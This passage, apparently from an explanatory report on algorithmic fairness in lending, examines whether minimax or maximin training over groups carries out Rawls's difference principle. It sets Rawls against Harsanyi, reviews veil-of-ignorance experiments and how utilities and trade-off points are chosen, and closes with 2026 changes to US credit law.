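### The group with the highest error may not be the worst off

The minimax algorithms and Rigobon's experiments measure prediction error, which can differ greatly from how people fare under the resulting decisions. Suppose everyone in group C has a score of 0.7 and everyone in group D a score of 0.1, and both scores are correct. The expected squared error is 0.21 in C and 0.09 in D, so minimax training would give priority to C. But a bank with a cut-off of 0.667 lends to everyone in C and nobody in D, which gives C a utility of 5.5 and D a utility of −0.1 under the loan matrix.

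The same problem arises with the Adult Income data. In Martinez and colleagues' study, an ordinary logistic regression correctly predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 for 92.3 per cent of women and 80.5 per cent of men. Fewer women in the data earned that much, so predicting a low income for a woman was usually right. Minimax training therefore treated men as the worst-off group, although few people would consider men the disadvantaged group if a lender used these predictions to choose customers. The training raised accuracy for men to 81.0 per cent and lowered it for women to 91.9 per cent, changes about as large as the variation between data splits.

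Overall error also hides differences between kinds of mistake. Wrongly predicting that someone will reoffend, for example, may put that person in jail. On COMPAS, the model with the lowest overall error made this mistake for about 37 per cent of the people in one group who did not reoffend. Diana and colleagues could reduce the highest such rate among the groups to 5 per cent, with an overall error of 39 per cent. Minimising that rate alone would be pointless, because a model that never predicts reoffending has a rate of zero.

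The algorithms don't require the loss to be a prediction error. Rigobon notes that it can represent any kind of harm, provided that the same measure applies to everyone. The minimax game needs losses between 0 and 1, so a designer could use (10 − u)/15, where u is the applicant's utility in the loan matrix. A repaid loan then has a loss of 0 and a default has a loss of 1. Refusing an applicant who would have repaid has a loss of 0.73, and refusing one who would have defaulted has a loss of 0.67. In the version that limits each group's loss, the bank's own loss can replace overall error.

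With these changes, minimax training is similar to choosing thresholds after training. If the scores are accurate and the bank may use group membership, the learner's best response to any set of weights is a threshold for each group, so the game can continue without refitting the model. If the bank may not use group membership, the learner needs one rule for everyone, and a rule that uses characteristics correlated with group membership may do better than a shared cut-off.

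## Does maximin over groups carry out Rawls's idea?

Minimax training can find a policy that is best for the worst-off group. Papers in fair machine learning often call such a policy Rawlsian, and some defend it with Rawls's arguments. But Rawls wrote about how to organise a whole society, and he attached conditions to his principle that a lending policy may not meet.

### The difference principle in Rawls's theory

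*Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (Buijsman, 2023) sets out Rawls's two principles of justice. The first gives everyone the same claim to a full set of equal basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if the better positions are open to everyone under fair equality of opportunity and the inequalities bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged members of society. This last condition is the difference principle, which maximin formulas are modeled on.

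Rawls puts liberties first and fair opportunity second, so the difference principle applies only to choices among arrangements that already satisfy both. Besides open competition, fair opportunity requires that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same chances, whatever class they come from.

These principles apply to what Rawls called the basic structure of society. The Prindle Institute (2026) lists its parts as the constitution, an independent judiciary, legally recognised property, the economy and the family. Such institutions shape whole lives, so Rawls compares people's life prospects. He measures these prospects in primary goods, which are things people need whatever their plans, such as liberties, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect.

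| | Rawls's difference principle | Maximin for one lending policy |
|---|---|---|
| What it governs | the basic structure | one bank's decisions |
| What it measures | life prospects in primary goods | expected utility from one decision |
| Whose position counts | the least advantaged class in society | the applicant group with the lowest average |
| What comes before it | equal liberties, then fair opportunity | nothing, unless the designer adds constraints |
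| What it trades off | nothing that ranks below it | the bank's profit |

Like Rawls's principle, the lending objective is based on how well the worst-off do in absolute terms, and levelling down does not improve its value. The rest of the table shows which features of the principle it leaves out.

The missing priorities can matter in practice. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) notes that an automated system can pass a statistical test of fairness and still infringe basic liberties, which makes it unjust on Rawls's view. A bank that scored applicants by their political activity might infringe those liberties even if its policy were the best possible for the worst-off group. The paper also notes that where discrimination is entrenched, whole groups may never get the chance to develop the qualifications they are judged on. An accurate credit score would then reflect the effects of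 unfair opportunity. Maximin might soften those effects, but Rawls's theory gives priority to removing their cause, for instance through equal access to education.

Along a maximin front, the planner trades the worst-off group's utility against the bank's profit, whereas under the difference principle, extra profit for the better-off counts only if it helps the least advantaged. *MinMax fairness* (Barsotti and Koçer, 2022) gives the example of surgeons, whose high pay can be just if it improves health care for everyone else. A bank may likewise need to cover its costs in order to keep lending. That reasoning supports a break-even requirement, which in the two-group loan example would still raise group B's utility to 2.36, but it does not support stopping earlier on the front, where profit is higher and group B's utility is lower.

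The starting point also differs. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, explains that Rawls measures mutual advantage from a benchmark of equal division. Rawls rejects measuring it from people's present situations in an unjust society, where luck has made property very unequal. The floors that Baumann suggests for each group are much closer to the benchmark Rawls rejects, because they guarantee what a group would get without any fairness requirement.

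### Can the principle apply to a bank at all?

Buijsman accepts that Rawls was describing a just society, but replies that companies are part of society and seriously affect its structure. A designer can then use Rawls to choose among fairness measures, by asking which one has the biggest effect on the most vulnerable group. In lending, this test need not lead to a maximin formula. Equal acceptance rates can burden a disadvantaged group with loans its members cannot afford, so Buijsman favours a measure that compares how often each group gets such loans.

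Some legal philosophers also read the scope of Rawls's principles broadly. Samuel Freeman reports that David Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kevin Kordana apply them to property, contract and tort law, and that he and Samuel Scheffler have defended similar views. On this reading, the law of loan contracts would have to satisfy the difference principle. Even so, the principle would apply to rules that bind all lenders, and would not directly determine where one bank should set its cut-off.

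*From fair predictions to just decisions?* (2022) places data-driven allocation outside the scope of Rawls's theory. It treats such decisions as problems of "local justice", which concern how relatively independent organisations allocate particular goods. The relevant principles are equality, desert, need and efficiency, and the right choice among them depends on the context. For example, a bank that lends to the applicants most likely to repay roughly follows the principle of desert.

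On this view, a bank could still adopt maximin as a local rule, but it would need a reason that applies to banks. Designers often try to find that reason in Rawls's veil of ignorance.

### An equal chance of being anyone

Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own class, talents or interests. He calls this situation the original position and argues that they would choose his two principles.

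The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment in the 1950s and reached a different result. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) assumes that the person choosing is equally likely to take any place in society and maximises expected utility. The value of a society is then the mean of its members' utilities. The veil therefore leads to the sum objective or to maximin, depending on how people behind it decide.

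In the earlier comparison, policy P gives three groups of equal size utilities of 2, 9 and 10, and policy Q gives them 5, 5 and 8. Someone with an equal chance of joining each group expects 7 from P and 6 from Q, so Harsanyi's chooser prefers P, whereas maximin selects Q. If the second and third groups remained equally likely, an expected-utility maximiser would prefer Q only if the chance of joining the first group were above one half. Harsanyi objects that maximin in effect treats the worst position as certain or nearly certain, and he finds no rational justification for this.

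Rawls grants that if people behind the veil used probabilities, equal ones would be reasonable, but he does not think they should rely on probabilities without evidence. Harsanyi answers with a choice between two free bets, one paying $100 if a candidate wins an election and the other paying $100 if the candidate loses. Anyone who picks a bet has in effect judged that outcome to be at least as likely as the other, so people who make such choices use probabilities even if they refuse to state them.

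Rawls also never recommended maximin for choices in general. In *A Theory of Justice*, he gives three conditions that favour it: people cannot estimate the probabilities well, they care little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures, and the other options could have intolerable outcomes. An irrevocable choice of social institutions might meet all three. These conditions weaken one of Harsanyi's examples, in which maximin tells someone to take a dull, badly paid job in New York because flying to an excellent one in Chicago carries a tiny risk of death. Rawls could agree that maximin is a bad rule for that choice. Harsanyi's stronger reply is that maximin gives sensible advice only where maximising expected utility would give nearly the same advice, because an intolerable outcome has a very low utility, which already lowers the expected utility of any option that risks it.

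The reply depends on what the utilities measure. Harsanyi infers them from people's choices between gambles. If someone pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, Harsanyi concludes that the $1,000 is worth at least a thousand times as much to that person as the $5. Rawls objects that such choices express attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance, while Harsanyi thinks they show how much each outcome matters to the person. Utilities inferred this way already reflect people's caution, and maximin adds more. The numbers in the loan matrix are instead a designer's judgements and may leave out applicants' dislike of risk. A designer could correct this by changing the matrix, without adopting maximin.

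### Two ideas of treating people as equals

Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, later separated maximin as a standard of fair distribution from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and gave reasons for the first that do not depend on the second. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, similarly argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about ideals, not about technical questions in decision theory. Rawls's model reflects ideals of autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's reflects impersonality, since it adds up utilities without regard to whose they are.

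Harsanyi and Rawls can both claim to treat people as equals. Harsanyi notes that assuming an equal probability of being each person gives everyone's interests the same weight. Rawls appeals to Kant's principle that people must treat one another as ends and never only as means. On his view, giving person A priority over person B because A would benefit more treats B as a means. Harsanyi finds this forced, because refusing B a resource that B had no prior right to does not use B for anything. He adds that if it did, giving absolute priority to a minor need of B's over a vital need of A's would also treat A as a means.

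Philosophers still disagree about which principles people would choose behind the veil of ignorance. Johan Gustafsson has argued that they would not choose the difference principle. Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019), in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, reply that he begs the question in favour of utilitarianism by assuming in his models that what is rational for one person is also rational for a group choosing together.

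Barsotti and Koçer use the veil of ignorance to defend minimax training for credit models. They reason that everyone behind the veil faces the same possibility of disadvantage and would therefore choose maximin. But equal chances are Harsanyi's premise, and they lead to optimizing the mean unless something else justifies extra caution. Barsotti and Koçer also argue that a designer cannot list every characteristic that might put someone at a disadvantage, such as an unrecorded disability. This is a good reason to look beyond the usual protected groups, but it does not determine how much weight the worst-off should get.

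Rawls's three conditions also fit ordinary lending badly. The bank knows how large the groups are and estimates each applicant's chance of repaying. Most people care about gains above the minimum, and many can apply again elsewhere. Rigobon adds that being in a dataset may itself reveal something about a person, so the veil is never complete. The case for caution is stronger where a mistake could make someone lose their home or freedom.

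### Harsanyi's patients

Harsanyi's best-known objections to the difference principle concern its results. In one example, two patients have pneumonia and there is enough antibiotic for only one. One patient is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. In another example, spare resources can pay either for advanced mathematics teaching for an exceptionally gifted person, or for training that would bring a trivial improvement to someone with a severe intellectual disability. The difference principle favours the less fortunate person both times, however small that person's gain. Harsanyi thinks that common sense and utilitarianism both favour helping the other person.

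Rawls had warned in his book that counterexamples prove little, because every theory is wrong somewhere and the question is which is the best approximation overall. Harsanyi responded that these cases concern the most basic principle of Rawls's theory, and that theories can only be compared where they disagree. In 1974, Rawls answered that maximin "is a macro not a micro principle" and was not meant for small-scale decisions such as how a doctor treats patients.

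Harsanyi considered this a very poor defence, because the examples are easy to scale up. For instance, a country must decide whether scarce medical staff should go first to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, and the choice may affect several hundred thousand people. Harsanyi also asked what number of people could mark the boundary between two sets of moral principles.

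The question about numbers partly misses Rawls's point, since the basic structure is defined by the kind of institution, not the number of people. But national health funding is hard to separate from that structure, so the enlarged example remains a problem. Rawls could also reply that he defines the least advantaged among people within a normal range of health and ability, so the cancer patient may fall outside the principle's scope. This reply protects the principle, but the principle then gives no guidance about the people hospitals have to choose between.

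Neither answer helps someone designing a maximin system to allocate treatment, because that is the kind of case Rawls excluded. The loan example has a milder version of the problem. When the bank could make only 100 loans, maximin required moving some of them to group B, although group A lost far more than group B gained.

Harsanyi does think maximin can serve as a practical approximation in subjects such as optimal taxation, because it requires less detailed comparisons between people than the sum of utilities does. A lender unsure of its utility matrix could adopt maximin for the same reason without accepting Rawls's theory.

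### What people choose behind a veil

Experiments cannot show which principle is just, but they can test predictions about what people would choose. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer ran the best-known ones in the 1980s and collected them in *Choosing Justice* (1992). Groups of five students studied four ways to distribute income:

- maximise the lowest income;
- maximise the mean;
- maximise the mean with a guaranteed floor;
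- maximise the mean with a limit on the range between the highest and lowest incomes.

The students discussed the options and tried to agree unanimously, without knowing which income class they would join. The experimenters then assigned the classes at random and paid each student according to the principle the group had chosen. Roughly four in five groups chose to maximise the mean income with a floor. Most of the others chose to maximise the mean without a floor, and almost none chose to maximise the lowest income.

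This result combines the sum objective with a sufficientarian constraint, so it supports neither Rawls nor Harsanyi. The level of the floor can determine which policy is best. Among the earlier policies, a floor of 2 allows P, which has the highest mean, while a floor of 3 rules P out and leaves Q as the best. However, the payments were small, so the experiments did not reproduce the grave stakes that Rawls's argument depends on.

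*Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (Weidinger et al., 2023) reports five studies with 2,508 participants in total. Each participant belonged to a group whose members had unequal prospects in a harvesting task, and chose between two principles for an AI assistant: prioritize the worst-off member or maximize the group's total harvest. Some participants knew their own position in the group and others did not.

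Participants behind the veil of ignorance chose to prioritize the worst-off more often, and mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choice. Their attitudes to risk and their politics did not adequately explain the difference. They were also more likely to stick with their choice after learning their position, even when changing it would have benefited them.

The two sets of experiments are compatible. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students could protect the worst-off with a floor, while Weidinger and colleagues' participants chose between two principles for an assistant and did not have that option. Weidinger and colleagues also measured the effect of hiding people's positions, so their results do not show that people would help the worst-off however much it hurt everyone else. Their setting is closer to a bank's policy than to a constitution, so the results are some evidence that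 the veil can guide local decisions.

### Averages inside the worst-off group

Maximin over groups may not favour the worst-off, even if a bank has good reason to favour them. Suppose the bank can offer either a standard loan or one with lower interest and a heavy penalty for late payment. Groups A and B have four borrowers each, and the penalty affects only one of the eight borrowers.

| | Borrowers in A | Mean of A | Borrowers in B | Mean of B |
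|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loan | 4, 6, 6, 8 | 6 | 1, 3, 3, 5 | 3 |
| Loan with penalty | 4, 6, 6, 8 | 6 | −1, 5, 5, 7 | 4 |

Maximin over groups selects the loan with the penalty because it raises B's mean from 3 to 4. But B's worst-off borrower, who is also the worst-off of all eight, falls from 1 to −1. The gains of B's other three borrowers outweigh this loss because the formula is utilitarian within each group.

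The result also depends on how the bank draws the groups. Suppose it divides the same people by age, and the only two young borrowers are the worst-off members of A and B. The young group's mean is 2.5 with the standard loan and 1.5 with the other, so maximin now selects the standard loan. Rigobon calls it "fairness gerrymandering" when group measures miss such differences within groups.

One reply is that Rawls also averaged within groups. Hertweck and colleagues, in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, note that he illustrates the difference principle with the average expectations of social classes and speaks of a "representative man". Shenoy and Martin likewise describe his leximin tie-break as a comparison between representatives of classes. According to *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006), the difference principle is usually misread as leximin over individuals, when Rawls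 gave priority to the total or average benefits of a least advantaged group that includes more than the very worst-off.

This reply justifies averaging, but over a different kind of group. Rawls picks out the least advantaged by their low position, so they have broadly similar prospects, and their average is some guide to how each of them fares. Women, or people from an ethnic minority, can be anywhere from very poor to very rich. A gain for the richest members can raise such a group's average without helping any of the least advantaged. A bank could come closer to Rawls's idea by grouping people by income and wealth, although gains and losses could still offset each other within a group.

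### Fair policies that do not add up

The second objection concerns many policies at once. Suppose a bank and an employer make decisions about the same two groups, and their utilities can be added.

| | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| Bank, first option | 4 | 4 |
| Bank, second option | 3 | 8 |
| Employer, first option | 4 | 4 |
| Employer, second option | 8 | 3 |
| Total if both choose the first | 8 | 8 |
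| Total if both choose the second | 11 | 11 |

Under maximin, each organisation chooses its first option, because the worse-off group gets 4 rather than 3. Each group then ends up with 8 when it could have had 11. So the society fails maximin even though each policy in it satisfies maximin. Franke (2024) named this problem in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*.

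The sum objective avoids it as long as the decisions do not affect one another, because maximising each part of a sum maximises the whole. Local maximin policies also add up if the same group is worst off under every option in every organisation. Each organisation then maximises that group's utility, so together they maximise the lowest total. The objection is therefore weaker where one group is disadvantaged almost everywhere, which is often the situation that worries fairness researchers.

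The objection is stronger when the group that is worst off within an organisation is doing well elsewhere. A bank sees only its own applicants and the effects of its own loans, so it may give priority to a group that has good schools, secure jobs and inherited wealth. Minimax training had a similar result on the Adult Income data, where it favoured men.

Decisions can also interact. Michelson (2022), in *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning*, argues that the field's metrics were designed for discrimination in classification tasks and cannot account for harms such as algorithmic collusion, in which firms' pricing algorithms together keep prices high. Each algorithm might treat all groups of customers alike even though every customer pays too much.

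Rawls judges the basic structure of society by the combined effect of its parts. A defender of local maximin might argue that some systems are large enough to count as institutions in Rawls's sense. For example, a credit score used by nearly every lender in a country would affect people's life prospects much more than one bank's cut-off does. But even that score would have to be assessed together with taxes, schools and the labour market. *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a response to Franke, suggests that taxing billionaires or introducing a universal basic income may do more than local rules. Such policies can take account of a person's whole position, which a lender rarely knows.

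### Group fairness as approximate justice

Most theories of justice describe an ideal distribution among individuals, but real decision systems never reach it, so some people get less than they should. Hertweck and colleagues, by contrast with the previous reply, treat group fairness as a test of whether these deviations disadvantage some groups more than others, without claiming that a group criterion puts a theory of justice into practice.

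A designer then has to measure both how close the distribution comes to the ideal and whether the deviations are biased. In one of their examples, all the students in a set deserve a B, but a teacher gives a C to everyone from a small group. The grades vary little overall, so the distribution looks nearly just, and only a comparison between groups reveals the bias. In another, a bank clerk decides every loan by tossing a coin. The groups do equally well, but equally deserving applicants get very different results.

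Hertweck and colleagues propose applying maximin to individuals by measuring the average utility of the worst-off 5 per cent, which avoids relying on a single outlier. For groups, they suggest comparing the worst-off 5 per cent of each group, or checking whether members of each group are equally likely to be among the worst-off 5 per cent overall.

With only eight borrowers, comparing the two loans requires a larger share, such as the worst-off quarter. That quarter averages 2 with the standard loan and 1.5 with the penalty. The worst-off quarter of each group is one borrower, and the gap between these two borrowers is 3 with the standard loan and 5 with the penalty. Both measures therefore favour the standard loan, whereas maximin over group averages favoured the loan with the penalty.

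The two measures can also conflict, and Hertweck and colleagues regard how to balance them as a moral question. One possible answer comes from Rawls, who puts fair opportunity before the difference principle. A designer following this order would first exclude policies with biased deviations and then choose the remaining policy that is best for the worst-off individuals. Requiring exactly equal deviations could bring back levelling down, so Hertweck and colleagues also consider a minimum level for each group's worst-off members.

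This account answers the objection about averages because it is based directly on the utilities of the people who have the least. It does not ensure that local policies together produce a just society, but it no longer depends on their doing so. A bank that passes both tests has evidence about how its own decisions treat the worst-off, and can leave open whether the society around it is just.

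## Who sets the utilities and picks the point on the front?

The loan matrix assigns +10 to a repaid loan and −5 to a default, which reflects a judgement that a repayment does twice as much good as a default does harm. Every policy the planners chose in the loan examples depends on judgements like this one. Even if everybody accepted the matrices, someone would still have to choose among the many policies on the front.

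### Six questions for a bank and its applicants

Hertweck and colleagues, who wrote the applicants' matrix, divide the choices into six questions:

1. How should we measure what the decision maker gains or loses?
2. How should we measure what the decision subjects gain or lose?
3. Which groups should we compare?
4. Which people within those groups have the same claim to utility?
5. Is the goal equality, maximin or some other pattern?
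6. How far should we pursue that goal when it costs the decision maker something?

The bank answers the first question. For the next four, it can consult representatives of the applicants, or experts in philosophy and the social sciences. Both sides then look at the front and discuss the sixth. On the third question, Hertweck and colleagues advise comparing only groups whose membership is a plausible cause of unequal outcomes or predictions, which makes it harder to choose groups that make an unfair policy look fair.

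A panel can set utilities without assigning monetary values to the outcomes. It can assign 0 to refusing an applicant who would default and 1 to a repaid loan, then rate the other two outcomes on that scale. In the loan matrix, a default then becomes −0.5 and refusing an applicant who would repay becomes −0.1, and no decision changes. But the panel must use the same two anchors for everybody, or the groups' utilities will not be comparable.

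Hertweck and colleagues define utility as what people have reason to want, so an expert's utility matrix may differ from what the applicants prefer. They only sketch how to elicit answers to their six questions, and the representatives in their lending example are imaginary. They argue that the questions are still worth asking because a designer who picks a standard fairness metric has already answered most of them without noticing.

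### How one number changes who benefits

Suppose groups E and F each have 100 applicants. E has 25 strong applicants with a score of 0.9 and 75 weaker ones with a score of 0.5. F has 30 strong applicants, also at 0.9, and 70 weaker ones at 0.4. The bank lends to all 55 strong applicants and then agrees to give up 8 units of profit, enough for 16 loans to weaker applicants in E or 10 in F.

With the usual matrix for both groups, group E is worse off, and the maximin and sum planners both spend the money on E. Now suppose group F's members have recently moved to the country and no other bank will serve them. The panel therefore raises from 1 to 4 the harm of refusing an applicant in F who would have repaid.

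| Harm of refusal in F | Utility of E | Utility of F | Maximin planner funds | Sum planner funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 2.27 | 16 loans in E | 16 loans in E |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.43 | 10 loans in F | 16 loans in E |

The utilities are those before the planner spends anything. The maximin planner now helps F instead of E. The sum planner compares gains per unit of profit, which stay at 6.0 in E and rise from 1.75 to 3.25 in F, so its choice stays the same. The worst-off group changes once the harm passes about 2.9, while the sum planner would not move money to F until the harm passed 9.5. (If the gains in the two groups had been close to begin with, a small change could have tipped the sum planner as well.)

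The revision also changes which group's applicants the equality planner turns away, with worse results for the people involved. Before the revision, the planner closes the gap with the least loss by turning away five or six of F's strong applicants, and afterwards by turning away three or four of E's.

Gupta and colleagues recommend sensitivity analysis because stakeholders may contest the utilities or estimate them badly. In this example, the most useful result to show a panel would be the switching point of 2.9. The same group is worst off whether the harm is 4 or 6, but a different group is worst off if it is 2.

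### What counts as zero

Hertweck and colleagues count only the utility that people gain or lose through the decision, not how well off they are overall. This is one of several possible baselines. In the table, the harm of refusal in F stays at 4, and only what the planner counts changes.

| What the planner counts | Utility of E | Utility of F | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of the decision, from the matrix's own zero | 1.75 | 1.43 | F |
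| Gain compared with a refusal | 2.35 | 3.63 | E |
| Whole situation, if E starts at 5 and F at 8 | 6.75 | 9.43 | E |

In the second row, F looks better off because refusal harms its members so much. A loan spares each strong applicant a larger harm, while people who are refused count as zero however much they suffer. A panel that raised the harm figure out of concern for F would get the opposite of what it wanted. The third row assumes that the newcomers are well paid and lack only a local credit history. The sum planner makes the same choice under all three baselines because they differ only by amounts that no policy can change.

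Counting applicants' whole situations comes closer to Rawls, who compares life prospects. But it requires facts about applicants that a bank seldom has, and it makes each lender compensate for disadvantages it did not cause. As a partial remedy, Hertweck and colleagues allow a loan to be given a higher value for members of a marginalised group. This changes the size of the gains but does not account for different starting points, so maximin may still favour a well-off group.

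### Ways of picking a point

Hertweck and colleagues offer no principled way to choose a point on the front. They suggest that the parties look for a bend, beyond which a small gain in profit requires a large loss of fairness. But some fronts have no bend. In the earlier example with groups A and B, the maximin front is a straight line because each loan to one of B's 80 weaker applicants costs the bank 0.8 and raises B's average utility by 0.014. The table applies several methods to this front, with illustrative settings.

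| Method | Extra loans in B | Bank's profit | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness floor: B must reach 2.00 | 45 | 20 | 2.01 |
| Profit floor: the bank keeps 90% of its maximum | 7 | 50.4 | 1.48 |
| Exchange rate: a unit for an applicant is worth 0.5 of profit | 0 | 56 | 1.38 |
| Exchange rate: a unit for an applicant is worth 0.6 of profit | 80 | −8 | 2.50 |
| Nash's rule, if the alternative is no lending | 0 | 56 | 1.38 |
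| Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, same alternative | 20 | 40 | 1.66 |

A fairness floor guarantees applicants a result but leaves the bank's cost open, while a profit floor guarantees the bank's result and leaves applicants with whatever the remaining money can fund. If the scores are wrong, the side without the guarantee bears the loss. An explicit exchange rate has the advantage of treating every extra loan alike. On a straight front, however, the chosen point jumps from one end to the other when the rate crosses about 0.57, whereas on a curved front it would move gradually.

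Bargaining rules start from a fallback, which is what each side gets if they fail to agree. John Nash's rule picks the point with the highest product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. It needs no common scale for profit and applicants' utility, because doubling the bank's units doubles every product without changing their ranking. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule measures each side's gain as a share of the most it could gain, and maximises the smaller share. With 20 extra loans, each side gets a little over 70 per cent of its largest possible gain.

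The outcome depends more on the fallback, which is what happens without an agreement, than on the bargaining rule, so the rule mostly reproduces the power the two sides already have. If the fallback is no lending at all, group B gains so much from the bank's favourite policy that Nash's rule selects it. If the fallback is that policy itself, the bank cannot gain from any agreement and will not make one. But if a regulator would otherwise force the bank to lend to all 200 people, at a loss of 28, the only point on the front that leaves neither side below its fallback is the far end, where B reaches 2.50 and the bank loses 8.

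### Seeing the front before setting a target

Gupta and colleagues want stakeholders to look at the attainable trade-offs before anyone sets a target. On German Credit, for example, a bank that committed to equality in advance would have missed how much less it would have given up under maximin. They consider every policy on a front legitimate and leave the choice to discussion.

This advice is good for setting the level of a target but more doubtful for choosing the principle. A bank that sees how much profit it would lose under equality and under maximin has an obvious incentive to choose maximin, because it costs less. If justice requires equality, the cost may be a reason to pursue equality less far, but it isn't evidence that justice requires something else. Hertweck and colleagues' order avoids this problem, because the parties agree on a principle at the fifth question and see the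 front only at the sixth. But they may commit to equality before noticing that it levels down. A panel could avoid both problems by looking at how each group fares under each principle before choosing one, and at the profit figures only afterward.

A harder objection is that the decision maker usually controls what the panel sees. The bank has the data, trains the model and decides which classes of policy to search. If it leaves out group-specific rules, for instance, equality will seem to require a much larger sacrifice than it does. Wilms and Heitz's method gives outsiders a partial check, because an auditor can use it to compute the front without the bank's model, but may still need the bank's scores.

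### A framework with several stakeholders

In *Beyond Predictions*, Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025) represent each stakeholder, such as a bank, an applicant or a regulator, by a reward function that gives every combination of action and outcome a value between 0 and 1. A prediction model estimates the outcomes, which yields each stakeholder's expected reward from each action. A compromise rule, such as maximin or Nash's, then selects the action. Users choose and weight several performance measures, and the system adopts the compromise rule with the highest weighted score.

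The compromise is between actors, so maximin here protects whichever actor does worst, which may be the bank. For example, rescaling both loan matrices to run from 0 to 1 makes a loan worth p to both the bank and the applicant. A refusal is then worth 0.67 to the bank and about 0.3 to the applicant.

| Compromise between bank and applicant | The bank lends above |
|---|---|
| Maximin | 0.31 |
| Highest product of rewards | 0.45 |
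| Highest sum of rewards | 0.48 |
| Nash's rule with refusal as the fallback | 0.67 |

Maximin selects the cut-off the applicants would choose, and Nash's rule selects the one the bank would choose. The rescaling treats the worst outcomes for the bank and the applicant as equally bad. The first three cut-offs depend on that assumption, although Vineis and colleagues describe the rescaling as harmless.

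They tested the framework on loans from the US platform Lending Club, where the system could grant a loan, grant a smaller one or refuse, and on data about home visits for infants. Strategies that served a single objective did well on accuracy but worse on demographic parity. More self-interested reward functions worsened the conflict between performance and fairness, and a better prediction model did not resolve it. No stakeholders took part, and the rewards were preset rules of thumb with random noise added. The experiments therefore show that the framework can be run, but not that anyone would accept its compromises. The framework also assumes that people report their preferences honestly.

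The final scoring also brings back the problem of who controls the options, because adding a strategy that nobody would choose can decide the winner. The system rescales each measure so that the best strategy on the list gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Suppose strategy X earns a profit of 10 with a fairness score of 4, Y earns 6 with a fairness score of 6, and both measures have equal weight. X and Y tie. If a strategy that earns nothing with a fairness score of 6 is added, Y beats X by 0.80 to 0.50. If the added strategy instead earns 10 with a fairness score of 0, X beats Y by 0.83 to 0.50.

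Vineis and colleagues acknowledge the danger of "participation washing", in which consultation makes a system look legitimate without giving the people consulted any influence over it. They cite critics who want affected people to have an enforceable role in monitoring and auditing. Such a role would have to include the power to add policies to the list.

### What people choose when someone explains the utilities

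Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) tested whether questions about utility change which fairness metric people prefer. In March 2024, 109 students of science and technical subjects in Zurich read about an agency that offers job coaching to the unemployed. The agency uses a model to predict who would find a job after coaching, and the model's decisions favour white job seekers over Black ones.

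In the baseline condition, 54 participants picked one of four metrics directly. The other 55 answered two questions that together determined a metric. They first chose one of three simple utility matrices. Under the first, coaching benefits everyone who gets it. Under the second, it benefits only those who then find a job. Under the third, every correct prediction counts as a benefit. Participants then decided whether to compare all job seekers or only those who would find a job. The counts below follow from the choices that Kandul and colleagues report.

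| What should be equal between the groups | Direct choice | Choice through utilities | Expected from random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 19 | 6 | 9 |
| Share who get coaching | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| Share who get coaching, among those who would find a job | 17 | 31 | 28 |
| Share who get coaching and find a job | 4 | 10 | 9 |

The questions clearly changed the answers, since accuracy was the most popular metric without the questions and the least popular with them. Kandul and colleagues emphasise the last row, which they consider the best fit to the scenario, and report a significant rise with a z-score of 3.28. However, the z-score calculated from their counts is about 1.7, which is below the usual threshold for significance.

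The last column suggests that random answering could explain the whole shift. Three of the six possible pairs of answers lead to the third metric, so participants who answered at random would have chosen it half the time, and the actual choices are statistically consistent with that. Kandul and colleagues recognise that such a framework can "funnel" people towards particular metrics and that someone could use it to manipulate them.

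The questions did not significantly change participants' final ratings of how fair the agency's decisions were. Those ratings depended mainly on the size of the gap shown by the metric each participant chose. The participants were also students judging a hypothetical case abroad. All four metrics measure equality between groups, so the experiment gives no evidence about whether people would prefer maximin or the sum.

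### What the law allows

A panel may also choose a policy that the bank cannot legally use. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) normally rules out separate cut-offs for groups defined by characteristics such as race or sex. Special purpose credit programs, which let lenders direct credit to disadvantaged groups, are an exception, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) narrowed it in April 2026. According to the CFPB's regulation page, *12 CFR Part 1002*, lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for these programs. In hiring, the Civil Rights Act has expressly barred employers since 1991 from using different cut-offs on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

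The same CFPB rule affects the search for less discriminatory alternatives, which are other practices that would serve the lender's purpose with less inequality. That search is part of disparate-impact law, which covers neutral-looking practices that hit one group harder. The CFPB now states that the ECOA recognises no liability for disparate impact. The rule's effective date is 21 July 2026, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress by its audit office, the GAO. The bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). In August, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission had done the same.

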